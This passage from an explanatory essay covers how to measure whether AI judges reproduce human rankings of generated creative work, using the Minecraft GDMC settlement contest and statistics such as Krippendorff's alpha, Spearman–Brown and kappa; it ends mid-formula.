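# Whether AI judges can reproduce human rankings of generated content, and how to measure a judge's reliability

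## The question and the ideas it needs

Programs now write stories, paint pictures, compose songs and build game worlds, and their developers need to know which program does it better. A computer can check who won a chess game or whether a sum is right, but creative work has no answer key, so a person or a program has to judge it. Those judgments determine how the generators (the programs or models that produce the works) are ranked. Developers increasingly give this task to AI. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) observes that a laboratory often uses another model to judge whether its new model writes better stories. Whether this is sound depends on how closely an AI judge can reproduce the ranking people would give, and on whether that human ranking is stable enough to be worth copying.

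Researchers have long marked translations and summaries against an approximate answer key, using BLEU and ROUGE, formulas that count the short runs of words a text shares with a reference text. Two good stories on the same theme may share almost no such runs, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) faults these formulas for missing a story's coherence and originality. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of story comparisons with human verdicts, starts from the same difficulty: open-ended narratives lack "ground truths", facts against which anyone could mark them. Even so, some aspects of a generated work can usually be checked. In a game, a program can check a well-defined rule by running it, while claims about the player's experience need human judgment, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends keeping the two separate. For example, software can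 test whether a door opens, but deciding whether the house behind it has any charm takes a judge, which here means any person or program that scores or compares generated works.

### A contest without a computable score

The Generative Design in Minecraft contest (GDMC) has faced this problem since 2018. Minecraft is a game set in a world of cubes, which players mine and stack into buildings. Entrants write a program that builds a settlement on a given Minecraft map without human help. Under the rules in *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC)* (Salge, Canaan and colleagues, 2018), every program runs on the same three maps, which no entrant has seen, and the judges receive the settlements without the entrants' names. Using unseen maps prevents entrants from designing one town by hand and submitting it as a "generator". *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (Salge, Green and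 colleagues) reports that the organisers chose three maps for the first round: a fairly level one with a river between two climates, a dense jungle, and a steep island. They wanted every program to be able to build something on the first map, and the third to be difficult for all of them.

The judges of that round included game designers, architects, urbanists, AI researchers and people who write modifications for Minecraft. The organisers asked them to walk through each map as a player would and to score each generator on four criteria:

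- Adaptability: does the settlement respond to the terrain, the climate and the materials at hand, and do different maps lead to different settlements?
- Functionality: can a player walk everywhere, find food and stay safe from monsters, and does the place serve its villagers?
- Evocative narrative: does the settlement tell a story about the people who built it and how it grew?
- Aesthetics: does it look good, with a consistent style, some variation and no jarring mistakes?

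Judges score each criterion from 0 to 10, and the organisers described what the scores mean so that different judges would use them in the same way.

| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0 | The design shows no consideration of the criterion |
| 1–4 | The design addresses some aspects of it |
| 5 | Comparable to a naive human; a human builder would be no surprise |
| 6–9 | Expert human work over a longer time, possibly by a group; the upper end might win a design prize |
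| 10 | Superhuman; surprising even from a dedicated group of experts |

These anchors were also meant to show progress from year to year. The first winner averaged 4.38, below the 5 assigned to a naive human builder, and the 2024 winner averaged 6.10. The higher score is evidence of better generators only if the two panels, six years apart, interpreted the anchors the same way, and the anchors leave room for doubt. In *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft*, a collection of experiences assembled by Salge, Aranha and colleagues (2021), the judge Quinn Kybartas called the step from a naive builder at 5 to a team of experts at 6 "such a bizarre jump". Michael Cook, another judge, wanted finer grades between 1 and 3 because he did not expect to use the upper half of the scale for a very long time.

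The organisers could have avoided such trouble by scoring settlements with a formula, but they chose not to because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. If the contest rewarded the number of buildings with doors, an entrant could cover the map in sheds. Salge and colleagues feared that programs would score well on the formula but produce settlements that no person would enjoy. They also doubted that a good formula existed. Spatial entropy, for instance, measures how disordered an arrangement of blocks is, but perfect regularity and pure randomness both make poor towns. The organisers conceded the irony that, after declining to reduce creative work to one number, they ask the judges for numbers and average them to find the winner.

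### Kinds of judge

GDMC's judges are mainly an expert panel, a small group the organisers pick for their knowledge. Panel members can explain their judgements, and several entrants cared more about the written comments than about their scores. However, experts have little time, which is one reason they judge each generator on only a few maps.

A public vote can gather more judgments than an expert panel, but from people with less expertise. In an early contest for programs that design Super Mario levels, people played two levels and said which they preferred. Several contributors to Salge and colleagues' 2021 collection wanted something similar for settlements. Tristan Smith, a judge, suggested that members of the public could form briefer impressions of many more outputs than the panel has time for. The organisers expected a crowd to give a statistically sounder result, but less of the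 feedback that entrants learn from.

Human choices can also be used as training data. A reward model is an AI judge that learns from examples of what people preferred and then scores new works. Fein and colleagues trained theirs on 43,827 pairs of stories. Many reward models return only a number or a preference, and *Rewarding Creativity* objects that neither explains why one story is better. A generative reward model uses a language model's ability to write, so it can give reasons along with its verdict.

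A prompted judge needs no special training. The developer gives the work and a set of instructions to a general language model, or to a vision model that also takes images, and asks for a score. *VibeGame* (2026), which presents a system that builds games from written requests, used two OpenAI models this way and found that the scores and the ranking changed with the model. One requirement for a racing game was at least ten tracks with different layouts. One of the errors the paper reports for GPT-5.5, the older of the two judges, involved a game whose selection screen showed twelve tracks but only four layouts.

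Other AI judges interact with the work before they score it. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), AI agents play each game through its graphical interface, as a person would, and score it against a list of requirements that people wrote. The full procedure in *GameAnything* (2026) checks a replay of the game, adds an independent playtest, and then reaches a verdict from the combined evidence. This approach is the nearest machine equivalent of a GDMC judge walking through a settlement. It takes more work than scoring a screenshot, and the verdict depends on which parts of the game the agent visited.

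### From single judgments to a ranking

A human ranking combines many people's scores or votes into an order, which depends partly on how they are combined. GDMC gives each generator a mean score on each of four criteria, and the final score is the plain mean of those four scores. The results in GDMC's *2024 Settlement Generation Competition* (2024) were as follows. The last column is a recalculation that leaves out adaptability.

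| Team | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics | Final score | Without adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecificProtagonist | 5.32 | 5.57 | 7.11 | 6.41 | 6.10 | 6.36 |
| Shadow Wizard Money Gang | 5.02 | 5.08 | 4.45 | 5.45 | 5.00 | 4.99 |
| PanderWorld | 2.80 | 5.45 | 5.55 | 5.23 | 4.76 | 5.41 |
| Niels-NTG | 2.55 | 4.68 | 4.43 | 5.70 | 4.34 | 4.94 |
| Last Minute | 2.77 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 4.05 | 2.64 | 2.59 |

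The same settlement takes first place whether or not adaptability counts. Leaving adaptability out does change second place, which is worth 300 dollars against 200 for third. PanderWorld, an underground settlement for pandas, then overtakes its rival, even though the judges' scores stay the same. The organisers chose to weight the criteria equally, and an AI judge that aims to reproduce the final order has to reproduce that choice too.

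A second weakness of averages is that judges who spread their scores more widely have more influence on the result. Suppose two judges give settlement X a 5 and settlement Y a 4, while a third, who uses the whole scale, gives X a 2 and Y an 8. Y wins on average, 5.33 to 4, although two of the three judges prefer X. The third judge may have seen something important or may just tend to give extreme scores, but the average is the same either way.

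Pairwise votes remove the scale. Judges see two works and choose one, so a cautious scorer and a bold one count equally. Cook and Kybartas both leaned towards ranking the entries instead of scoring them. To turn such votes into a ranking, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The model gives each generator a positive number *s*, its strength, and assumes that the chance of generator *i* beating generator *j* is

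P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Take three generators, A, B and C, and thirty votes on each pair. A beats B by 20 votes to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and A beats C by 24 to 6. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these votes exactly:

- A against B: 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67, or 20 votes in 30
- B against C: 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67, or 20 votes in 30
- A against C: 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80, or 24 votes in 30

The ranking is therefore A, B, C. Only the ratios between the strengths matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would work equally well. Real votes rarely fit any set of strengths exactly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The model can also estimate missing comparisons. If nobody had compared A with C, the other two results would still imply odds of four to one in A's favour, which is two to one multiplied by two to one. People therefore don't have to compare every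 pair, which saves a lot of work, because the eleven entries GDMC received in 2020 make 55 pairs.

The saving depends on the assumption that one number per generator describes what voters like. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 20 votes to 10, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts a tie in every pairing, even though voters had a clear preference in each. This could happen if voters attend to beauty in one pairing and to usefulness in another. Pairwise votes also don't measure absolute quality, so three bad settlements can produce the same strengths as three excellent ones. This is partly why GDMC's organisers, who wanted to compare entries with the work of human builders, chose scores.

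Fein and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models, which use the same formula. A neural network gives each story a score *r*, the story's strength is *e* to the power *r*, and training adjusts the network until the stories that people preferred tend to score higher. A difference of 0.69 between two scores means odds of about two to one that a person would choose the higher-scoring story.

### Reliability, agreement, consistency and validity

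People call a judge "reliable" to mean several distinct things. Reliability, in the strict sense, is how much a measurement would stay the same with other judges or on another occasion. Agreement is how closely two judges, or a judge and a ranking, match on the same works. Consistency is how often a single judge repeats its own verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is whether the judgment measures the quality it is meant to measure.

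A program that scores settlements by counting their blocks can agree perfectly with a human panel and still have almost no validity as a measure of quality. Suppose the panel ranks a walled town first, a village second and a hut third, and the program counts 9,000, 4,000 and 300 blocks, which gives the same order. The program is also perfectly consistent, because a recount gives the same totals, and the measurement is reliable, because any other counting program would return them too. But if a solid cube of 10,000 stone blocks is added beside the hut, the program ranks the hut first, while a sensible panel would still rank it third. A test on the original three settlements would not have revealed this fault.

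Human panels can fail in a similar way. In their first-year report, Salge and colleagues found decent agreement among their judges but admitted that validity was harder to establish. They argued that because the judges worked from a list of questions, the scores should relate to what the questions covered. Jean-Baptiste Hervé, one of the organisers, later noticed that a generator's aesthetics score was related to its overall grade, and wondered whether some judges let a settlement's looks influence their view of its functionality. If so, the judges could agree closely on functionality scores that were really measuring looks.

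### What Thawonmas proposed in 2021

Ruck Thawonmas, a professor at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, advised ICE_JIT, a team that entered a Japanese-style settlement generator in 2020. In his contribution to Salge and colleagues' 2021 collection, he called human evaluation "almost OK", but wrote that judges appeared to spend unequal time on the task and might have missed important features. He suggested developing either a metric for telling which judges are reliable or a reliable AI judge. He also wanted the organisers to publish logs of the human judges' actions and movements together with their scores, in a format like that of MineRL, a project that records people playing Minecraft. Finally, he proposed a sister contest in which entrants would submit AI judges that aimed to produce a ranking similar to that of reliable human judges.

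The suggestions depend on one another. The sister contest needs a human ranking as its target, and Thawonmas wanted that ranking to come from reliable judges, so someone must first identify them. He did not define the metric for reliability. If it rewarded judges for agreeing with the majority, it would exclude an expert who was the only one to notice that a bridge leads nowhere, and the AI judges would then learn to overlook that flaw. Logs could help by showing whether the dissenting judge had crossed the bridge and the others had not.

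An AI judge that reproduces the human ranking is also in tension with the contest's founding principle, because it is a computable score and the organisers had refused to use one. Entrants who could run the judge themselves could tune their generators to score well on it. Still, one of the organisers' secondary goals was that their human evaluations might one day inform such a measure.

A contest much like the one Thawonmas described has since taken place for music. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge*, invited programs that predict how musically trained experts will score AI-generated songs, and ranked the programs by how well they matched the experts. Eighteen valid entries predicted overall musicality. The organisers hope that developers will also use such judges as reward functions, training song generators to raise the judge's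 score. GDMC's founders designed their contest to keep entrants from training their generators this way.

GDMC has kept its human judges. The 2025 call, on the IEEE Conference on Games' *GDMC* page, describes a panel of expert and public judges who score the same four criteria, and the organisers again announce human judges for 2026 in the IEEE Conference on Games' *Competitions* listing. DareFightingICE, a fighting game for research that Thawonmas directs, has moved faster towards AI judging. It has a contest for sound designs that let people play without seeing the screen. Under the 2025 rules in the IEEE Conference on Games' *DareFightingICE Sound Design Competition*, sighted people played blindfolded and answered a survey about the sound, and part of the score came from an AI player that relies on hearing alone. For 2026 the organisers announced that large audio models, which are AI systems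 that take sound as input, would judge the aesthetics, and that AI agents would test each design by playing the game by sound alone.

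## Reliability of human judges

Inter-rater reliability is the part of reliability that depends on who the judges are. If GDMC had sent its 2018 settlements to a different panel of eight, the same program might have won, or the order might have changed because the new judges had different preferences. Organizers rarely judge a contest twice with different panels, so researchers estimate inter-rater reliability from how closely the judges on a single panel agree.

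Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, list the conditions for estimating reliability. The judges must follow the same instructions but work separately, the works must be a random sample of those under study, and the judges must be ordinary enough that researchers could recruit others like them. GDMC's judges share a set of instructions, but a similar panel would be hard to find because the organisers recruited the 2018 judges mainly from their own advisory board.

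### Measures of agreement

Take three invented judges who score four settlements on GDMC's scale from 0 to 10.

| Settlement | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| X | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Z | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo score the same settlements. Ben gives each one two points less than Ana does, but ranks them in the same order. Cleo's average score is the same as Ana's, but she ranks the settlements differently. Ben therefore agrees with Ana better than Cleo does if we compare rankings, but worse if we compare average scores.

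The Pearson correlation looks at whether two judges' scores rise and fall together. For each work, it takes the distance of each judge's score from that judge's own average, and combines these distances as follows:

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the two judges' scores for work *i*, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages. The value of *r* is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one judge's scores fall in a straight line as the other's rise. Ana and Ben correlate at 1.00 because subtracting the averages removes Ben's harshness. Ana and Cleo correlate at 0.30. For a larger panel, researchers often calculate *r* for every pair of judges and report the mean, called the average pairwise correlation.

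The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works. For Ana and Ben, the estimated variance is 1.67 between settlements and 2.00 between judges, with no residual variance. The absolute agreement form counts the difference between judges as disagreement, which gives 1.67 / (1.67 + 2.00) = 0.45. The consistency form leaves that difference out, which gives 1.67 / 1.67 = 1.00. Despite its name, this form compares different judges and doesn't test whether one judge repeats a verdict. If a study reports "the intraclass correlation" without naming the form, readers can't tell whether differences in the judges' harshness lowered it.

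Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. As Krippendorff (2011) sets out in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, the general formula is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed among scores for the same work and *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect if scores had nothing to do with the works. For numerical scores like GDMC's, disagreement is the squared difference between two scores. Ana and Ben differ by 2 on every settlement, so *D*ₒ is 4. To find *D*ₑ, put all eight of their scores in one pool and average the squared difference over every possible pair, which comes to 5.14. Alpha is then 1 − 4 / 5.14 = 0.22. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

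| Measure | Ana and Ben | Ana and Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Ben's scores correlate perfectly with Ana's by Pearson's measure, but they agree with hers less than Cleo's do by Krippendorff's. Which measure to use depends on how the organisers will use the scores. If every judge scores every settlement and only the order matters, Ben's harshness doesn't affect the ranking, because he lowers all the entries equally. If each judge scores only some of the entries, the settlements Ben scores are at a two-point disadvantage to those Ana scores. His harshness also matters on GDMC's anchored scale, where Ana's 6 for settlement Z means expert human work and Ben's 4 puts the same settlement below a naive human builder.

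Alpha can be calculated even when some scores are missing, because it compares whatever pairs of scores each work has received. That would suit GDMC, where only some judges return a complete evaluation (Hervé and Salge, 2021). Researchers can also choose how heavily alpha counts different disagreements. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people read newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger from 0, a sure loser, to 3, a likely winner. Across 40 articles, alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took account of the order of the ratings, but 0.48 when every mismatch counted equally, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

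Social scientists commonly require an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions when it falls between 0.67 and 0.80. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled their data and estimated a 95 per cent chance that the true alpha for the newspaper ratings was below 0.80. They consider it irrelevant to test whether judges agree more than chance would predict, because scores must be much closer to perfectly reliable than such a test requires before anyone should rely on them.

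### GDMC's first panel

In GDMC's first year, eight judges scored four entries. Their average scores were as follows.

| Entrant | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filip Skwarski | 5.42 | 4.71 | 3.17 | 4.21 | 4.38 |
| Rafael Fritsch | 2.81 | 3.25 | 2.46 | 3.79 | 3.08 |
| Adrian Brightmoore | 2.33 | 2.21 | 2.13 | 3.54 | 2.55 |
| Changxing Cao and Shaofang Ye | 0.96 | 2.96 | 2.13 | 2.75 | 2.20 |

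Salge and colleagues found an average Pearson correlation of 0.51 across the 28 pairs of judges. Seven of the eight judges chose Skwarski as the winner. If the judges had picked winners at random, seven or more would have chosen the same entry about once in 650 contests, so Skwarski's victory was very unlikely to be luck.

The ranking is less certain below first place. Judges can be nearly unanimous about the winner, and their scores can correlate fairly well, even when they disagree about the order of the rest. Suppose one judge gives four entries 6, 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 6, 1, 2 and 3. They put the bottom three in opposite orders, yet their scores correlate at 0.71 because both rate the same entry far above the others. In the real contest, Brightmoore finished 0.35 points ahead of Cao and Ye, although the judges scored Cao and Ye higher on functionality. One judge could have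 erased that lead by changing one overall score by 2.8 points.

The following year even first place was close. Generative Design in Minecraft's *Settlement Generation Challenge 2019* lists Skwarski first with 5.50 and Julos14 second with 5.39. Eleven judges scored that round, so any one of them could have reversed the result by changing their overall score for either entrant by just over a point.

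### What averaging adds

A panel's average is more reliable than any one of its members, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, estimates by how much. If *r* is the average correlation between two judges and *k* is the number of judges, the reliability of their average is

*R* = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

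For GDMC's first panel this gives (8 × 0.51) / (1 + 7 × 0.51) = 4.08 / 4.57 = 0.89.

Suppose that 51 per cent of the variance in each judge's scores is shared by all the judges and 49 per cent is specific to that judge. Averaging eight judges leaves the shared part unchanged and cuts the specific part to an eighth, or about 6 per cent. The shared part then makes up 51 / (51 + 6), or 0.89, of the variance in the average score. By the same formula, the share is 0.68 for two judges, 0.81 for four and 0.94 for sixteen, so each doubling of the panel adds less than the last.

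The 0.89 is the expected correlation between this panel's averages and those of a second panel of eight similar judges. It does not measure how closely individual judges agree. Thirty judges whose ratings correlate with one another at only 0.20 would produce an average with a reliability of 0.88. Cronbach's alpha, which many studies report for panels, can also be high when individual judges agree only weakly. It is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff accept Cronbach's alpha as a measure of how reliable an average is, but reject it as a measure of agreement. The noise left in the average also limits how well any AI judge can match it.

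The formula assumes that the judges are interchangeable, meaning that their scores vary by about the same amount and follow the shared element equally well, and that their errors are independent. If a tall tower impresses all eight judges so much that they overlook the town's lack of food, the formula counts their shared mistake as signal. Discussion between judges can have the same effect. In their 2021 collection of experiences, Salge and colleagues describe two GDMC judges who broadcast their judging sessions on YouTube and similar platforms. One session, by Tommy Thompson, drew several competitors and a lively discussion. The attention was useful to the contest, but a judge who watched such a session before scoring would no longer be independent.

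Four entries are also very few for estimating a correlation. If two judges gave four settlements random scores from a normal distribution, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, and about one in four would be 0.51 or higher. Averaging over 28 pairs of judges makes the figure less variable, but every pair judged the same four programs. If the organisers correlated all four category scores instead of the overall ones, each correlation would use sixteen scores from each judge, but still for only four programs.

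The 0.89 also depends on which programs entered. An outstanding entry raises the correlation between all the judges who recognise it. The same panel would correlate less in a year with four evenly matched programs, just as readers barely agree on pairs of stories that are close in quality. The 0.89 is therefore a fair illustration of what averaging does, but only rough evidence about this panel.

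### Assessing a single judge

Thawonmas wanted a metric that identifies reliable judges. The simplest candidate is the correlation between one judge's scores and the average of the other judges' scores. The average has to exclude the judge being tested, since otherwise that judge's scores are partly compared with themselves. In a panel of eight where every pair correlates at 0.51, each judge would correlate at 0.67 with the average of the other seven, and at 0.76 with an average that included their own scores. A correlation of 0.67 would therefore be typical for such a panel, though it might look weak on its own.

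An average correlation of 0.51 could also result from one very unusual judge. If one member's scores were unrelated to everyone else's, the other seven would have to correlate with one another at 0.68 to produce the same average. Dropping that judge would raise the estimated reliability of the panel's average to 0.94. Whether the ranking would improve depends on why that judge differed, which cannot be determined from the correlation.

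Blind repeats measure a judge's consistency by giving the judge the same work more than once, without saying so, and comparing the scores. The best-known results come from *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008), which tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines that included three glasses poured from the same bottle. Only about 10 per cent of the judges kept their scores for the identical wine within a single medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes scored it anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

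*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* presents a pass-or-fail test in which a judge must give similar awards to repeated glasses of the same wine. The organisers decide how many neighbouring awards count as similar, which affects how easily a judge could pass by luck. If a judge chose at random among four possible awards, from no award to gold, the chance of giving three identical glasses the same award would be 1 in 16. If two neighbouring awards counted as similar, the chance of passing would rise to about 1 in 3. In results from a major competition, few judges passed the test, and many of those who failed had vast professional experience. Long experience is a common reason for inviting someone onto a panel, so this result is a warning for contests that select judges by reputation.

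Wine suits blind repeats because one glass of red looks much like the next, whereas a settlement is easier to recognise. David Mason's 2020 generator dug a massive quarry into every settlement, so a judge who had seen one would easily recognise the repeat. To disguise a repeat, GDMC's organisers could mirror the map or wait several months before showing it again. They could also have the generator build a second settlement on similar ground, but any change in the score might then reflect a real difference between the two. Tasters also face problems that settlement judges do not, such as a palate that tires over 30 wines, so Hodgson's percentages may not apply to other creative work.

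Statistical models can separate a judge's severity from the judge's inconsistency. The basic form is

score = quality of the work − severity of the judge + remainder

Applied to Ana, Ben and Cleo, a simple version of the calculation goes like this:

- Subtract each judge's own average from that judge's scores. The averages are 4.5 for Ana, 2.5 for Ben and 4.5 for Cleo, so Ben is two points more severe than the others.
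- Average the adjusted scores for each settlement, to get the panel's view of it once severity is out of the way.
- Measure how far each judge's adjusted scores typically fall from the panel's view. The typical distance (the root mean square) is 0.53 points for Ana and for Ben, and 1.05 for Cleo.

Ben is harsh but as steady as Ana, so an organiser can correct his scores by adding two points. Cleo's scores can't be corrected so simply. When several people mark essays, examiners often use a fuller version of this correction called the many-facet Rasch model, which also allows for some criteria being harder to score well on than others. It works even if each person marks only some of the essays, provided that enough essays have more than one marker to link all the markers.

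### Agreement as evidence of quality

Creativity researchers use the consensual assessment technique, published by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in 1982, which treats agreement among judges as evidence of validity as well as reliability. Its premise is that a work is creative to the extent that suitable observers, judging independently, agree that it is. In a typical study, participants all make the same kind of thing, such as a collage from a fixed set of materials. People who know the field then rate the works in random order, comparing them with one another rather than with the field's masterpieces. The researcher gives these judges no training and no definition of creativity. If their ratings agree well enough, the researcher uses each work's average rating as its creativity score.

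The argument for the technique is that no better standard exists, and that experts who agree without conferring or being given criteria must be responding to something in the works. But they may also share tastes acquired from the same teachers or the same period. Amabile's procedure guards against one form of this problem by having the judges also rate qualities such as technical skill and visual appeal, so that the researcher can check that the creativity ratings don't just duplicate these other ratings.

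GDMC also uses independent experts. Its organisers rely on them to interpret the criteria, but give them guiding questions and an absolute scale. The experts also score each quality separately, so a similar check is possible. Hervé and Salge calculated rank correlations between the scoring categories for ten generators from 2018 to 2020.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Aesthetics and overall score | 0.93 |
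| Narrative and aesthetics | 0.88 |
| Functionality and overall score | 0.87 |
| Adaptability and overall score | 0.82 |
| Functionality and aesthetics | 0.76 |
| Narrative and overall score | 0.73 |
| Adaptability and functionality | 0.67 |
| Adaptability and aesthetics | 0.64 |
| Functionality and narrative | 0.44 |
| Adaptability and narrative | 0.37 |

The correlation of 0.93 between aesthetics and the overall score is partly arithmetic, because aesthetics makes up a quarter of the overall score. Even if the four categories were unrelated, each would correlate at about 0.5 with their mean. The correlation of 0.88 between narrative and aesthetics is better evidence that looks influence other scores, since neither score contains the other. An attractive settlement may lead judges to imagine a story behind it, which psychologists call a halo effect. Hervé and Salge point out that a skilled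 programmer may also do well at both, and which explanation is right cannot be determined from their data. They also pooled three years of scores from panels of different sizes. If later entries were better overall, or later judges more generous, scores in every category would rise together.

The organisers could test these explanations by having some judges score only narrative and others only aesthetics. If the correlation stayed near 0.88, it would reflect the settlements themselves, and if it fell sharply, the halo effect would be the more likely cause. They could also make a second version of one town with the same layout but uglier walls. If a judge gave that version a lower functionality score, appearance would be affecting the judge's scores for functionality.

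The four categories also leave out some of what judges mention in their written comments. Hervé, Salge and Warpefelt (2023), in *An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria*, studied comments by 17 judges from the first three years, labelled what each passage was about and grouped the labels into fifteen themes. Judges often mentioned variety, usually as something good, although it was not a judging criterion. They complained when houses looked too alike, but also wanted them to look as if they belonged to the same town. They disagreed about which features should vary, and about whether some things were matters of style or quality.

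Judges may use unlisted criteria, because the organisers told them that the guiding questions were only illustrations. Two judges can therefore give the same score for different reasons. Some judges praised an entry as impressive for an algorithm, while others held it to human standards. Expectations also changed over time. In the first year, judges considered programs innovative if they built with materials that matched the local climate, but by the fourth year they criticised the same technique as boring. A panel's agreement is thus partly agreement about what counts as new that year, and a similar panel a few years later might agree just as closely on a lower score.

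One judge in 2021 reported scoring every settlement by the official guide and finding that their favourite did not get the most points. That judge may have followed the instructions perfectly. If so, the scores measured the four criteria well but were a poor guide to which settlement the judge liked best, and an AI judge trained on them would learn the criteria.

### Unreliable judges and different tastes

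When a judge disagrees with the rest of the panel, the cause may be carelessness, a different taste or a gap in knowledge. A single round of scores isn't enough to show which. Any of the three could explain Cleo's typical distance of 1.05 points from the panel.

Having judges score the same work twice can identify carelessness. If Cleo scores the four settlements again some months later and gives 5, 2, 6 and 5 as before, her disagreement with Ana and Ben is stable, but if she gives 4, 6, 3 and 5, most of it was noise. A stable taste should also predict her scores for new work. If Cleo values a strong story above a convenient road, she should favour next year's most evocative settlements too, and other judges with the same priorities should tend to agree with her.

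A gap in a judge's knowledge is harder to detect, because it can produce the same verdict every time. Hervé and colleagues found that judges differed widely in how often they commented on gameplay, and suspected that some had little experience of Minecraft. Michael Cook, who does not play it regularly, admitted in the 2021 collection that he often forgot factors such as the lighting that keeps monsters away. A judge like this could score consistently in blind repeats and still overlook dark streets. The organisers could remind the judge about monsters and ask for a second score. If the score drops, the judge had forgotten something relevant, and if it doesn't change, the judge already knew about the monsters and didn't consider them a problem.

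Some disagreements between judges involve facts that anyone can check. The 2018 entries included a door that opened straight into water and a town split by a river with no way across. A judge who gave that town a high functionality score may have missed the river, which would be a mistake, or may have noticed it and decided that the town's other facilities made up for the missing bridge. Written comments or a record of where the judge walked can show which happened.

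If judges disagree because their tastes differ, adding more judges will not remove the disagreement. Suppose five judges give a fantasy village 8 and a modern city 4, while three judges give the village 3 and the city 9. The village wins on average, by 6.1 to 5.9. The averages are nearly equal, although every judge scored the two settlements at least four points apart. A panel of eighty with the same mix of tastes would produce the same averages. The organisers would learn more by publishing the two groups' rankings separately.

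## Agreement between an AI judge and a human ranking

An AI judge can agree with people on verdicts about individual works, on the order of the generators, or only on which generator is best. Each kind of agreement has its own measure, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

### Single verdicts

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose a person and an AI judge both decide whether each of 100 settlements would be fit to live in. The person passes 90, and the AI judge passes 75 of those 90 and no others. They agree on 75 passes and 10 failures, so their raw agreement is 85 per cent.

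Two judges who pass most settlements will agree often even if neither looks at them. Both would pass the same settlement in 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5 per cent of cases and fail the same one in 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5 per cent, so chance alone gives 70 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5. An AI judge that passed all 100 settlements would agree with the person on 90 of them, more than the 85 in the example, but its kappa would be 0 because 90 is no better than chance.

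For similar raw agreement, kappa is higher when the verdicts divide more evenly. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, six people each checked an AI judge's verdicts on 30 answers. They agreed with the judge on 86.7 per cent, with a kappa of 0.71, which implies chance agreement of about 54 per cent. This was close to the agreement between pairs of people, which was 88.9 per cent with a kappa of 0.76.

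On a scale like GDMC's, plain kappa penalizes a 5 against a 6 as much as a 0 against a 10. Quadratic weighted kappa, which is standard in research on essay marking, weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Both also fall when one judge is harsher than the other, a difference that correlation ignores. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI judges and found that 36 correlated with human scores at 0.80 or more, but only 27 of these also matched people by kappa.

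### Rankings

The table below shows the final scores from GDMC's 2024 contest and how three invented AI judges, P, Q and R, rank the same five entries.

| Team | Final score | Panel | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecificProtagonist | 6.10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Shadow Wizard Money Gang | 5.00 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PanderWorld | 4.76 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Niels-NTG | 4.34 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Last Minute | 2.64 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

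Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a judge orders as people do. Five entries make ten pairs. If judge P swaps only second and third place, it gets one pair wrong and the other nine right, for an accuracy of 0.9.

Kendall's tau, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, uses the same count but runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / [*n*(*n* − 1) / 2]

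*C* is the number of pairs in the same order, *D* the number in the opposite order, and *n* the number of entries. For P this gives (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. If there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. A judge that orders pairs by tossing a coin averages 0.5 on accuracy and 0 on tau.

Spearman's correlation, ρ, looks at how far each entry has moved:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

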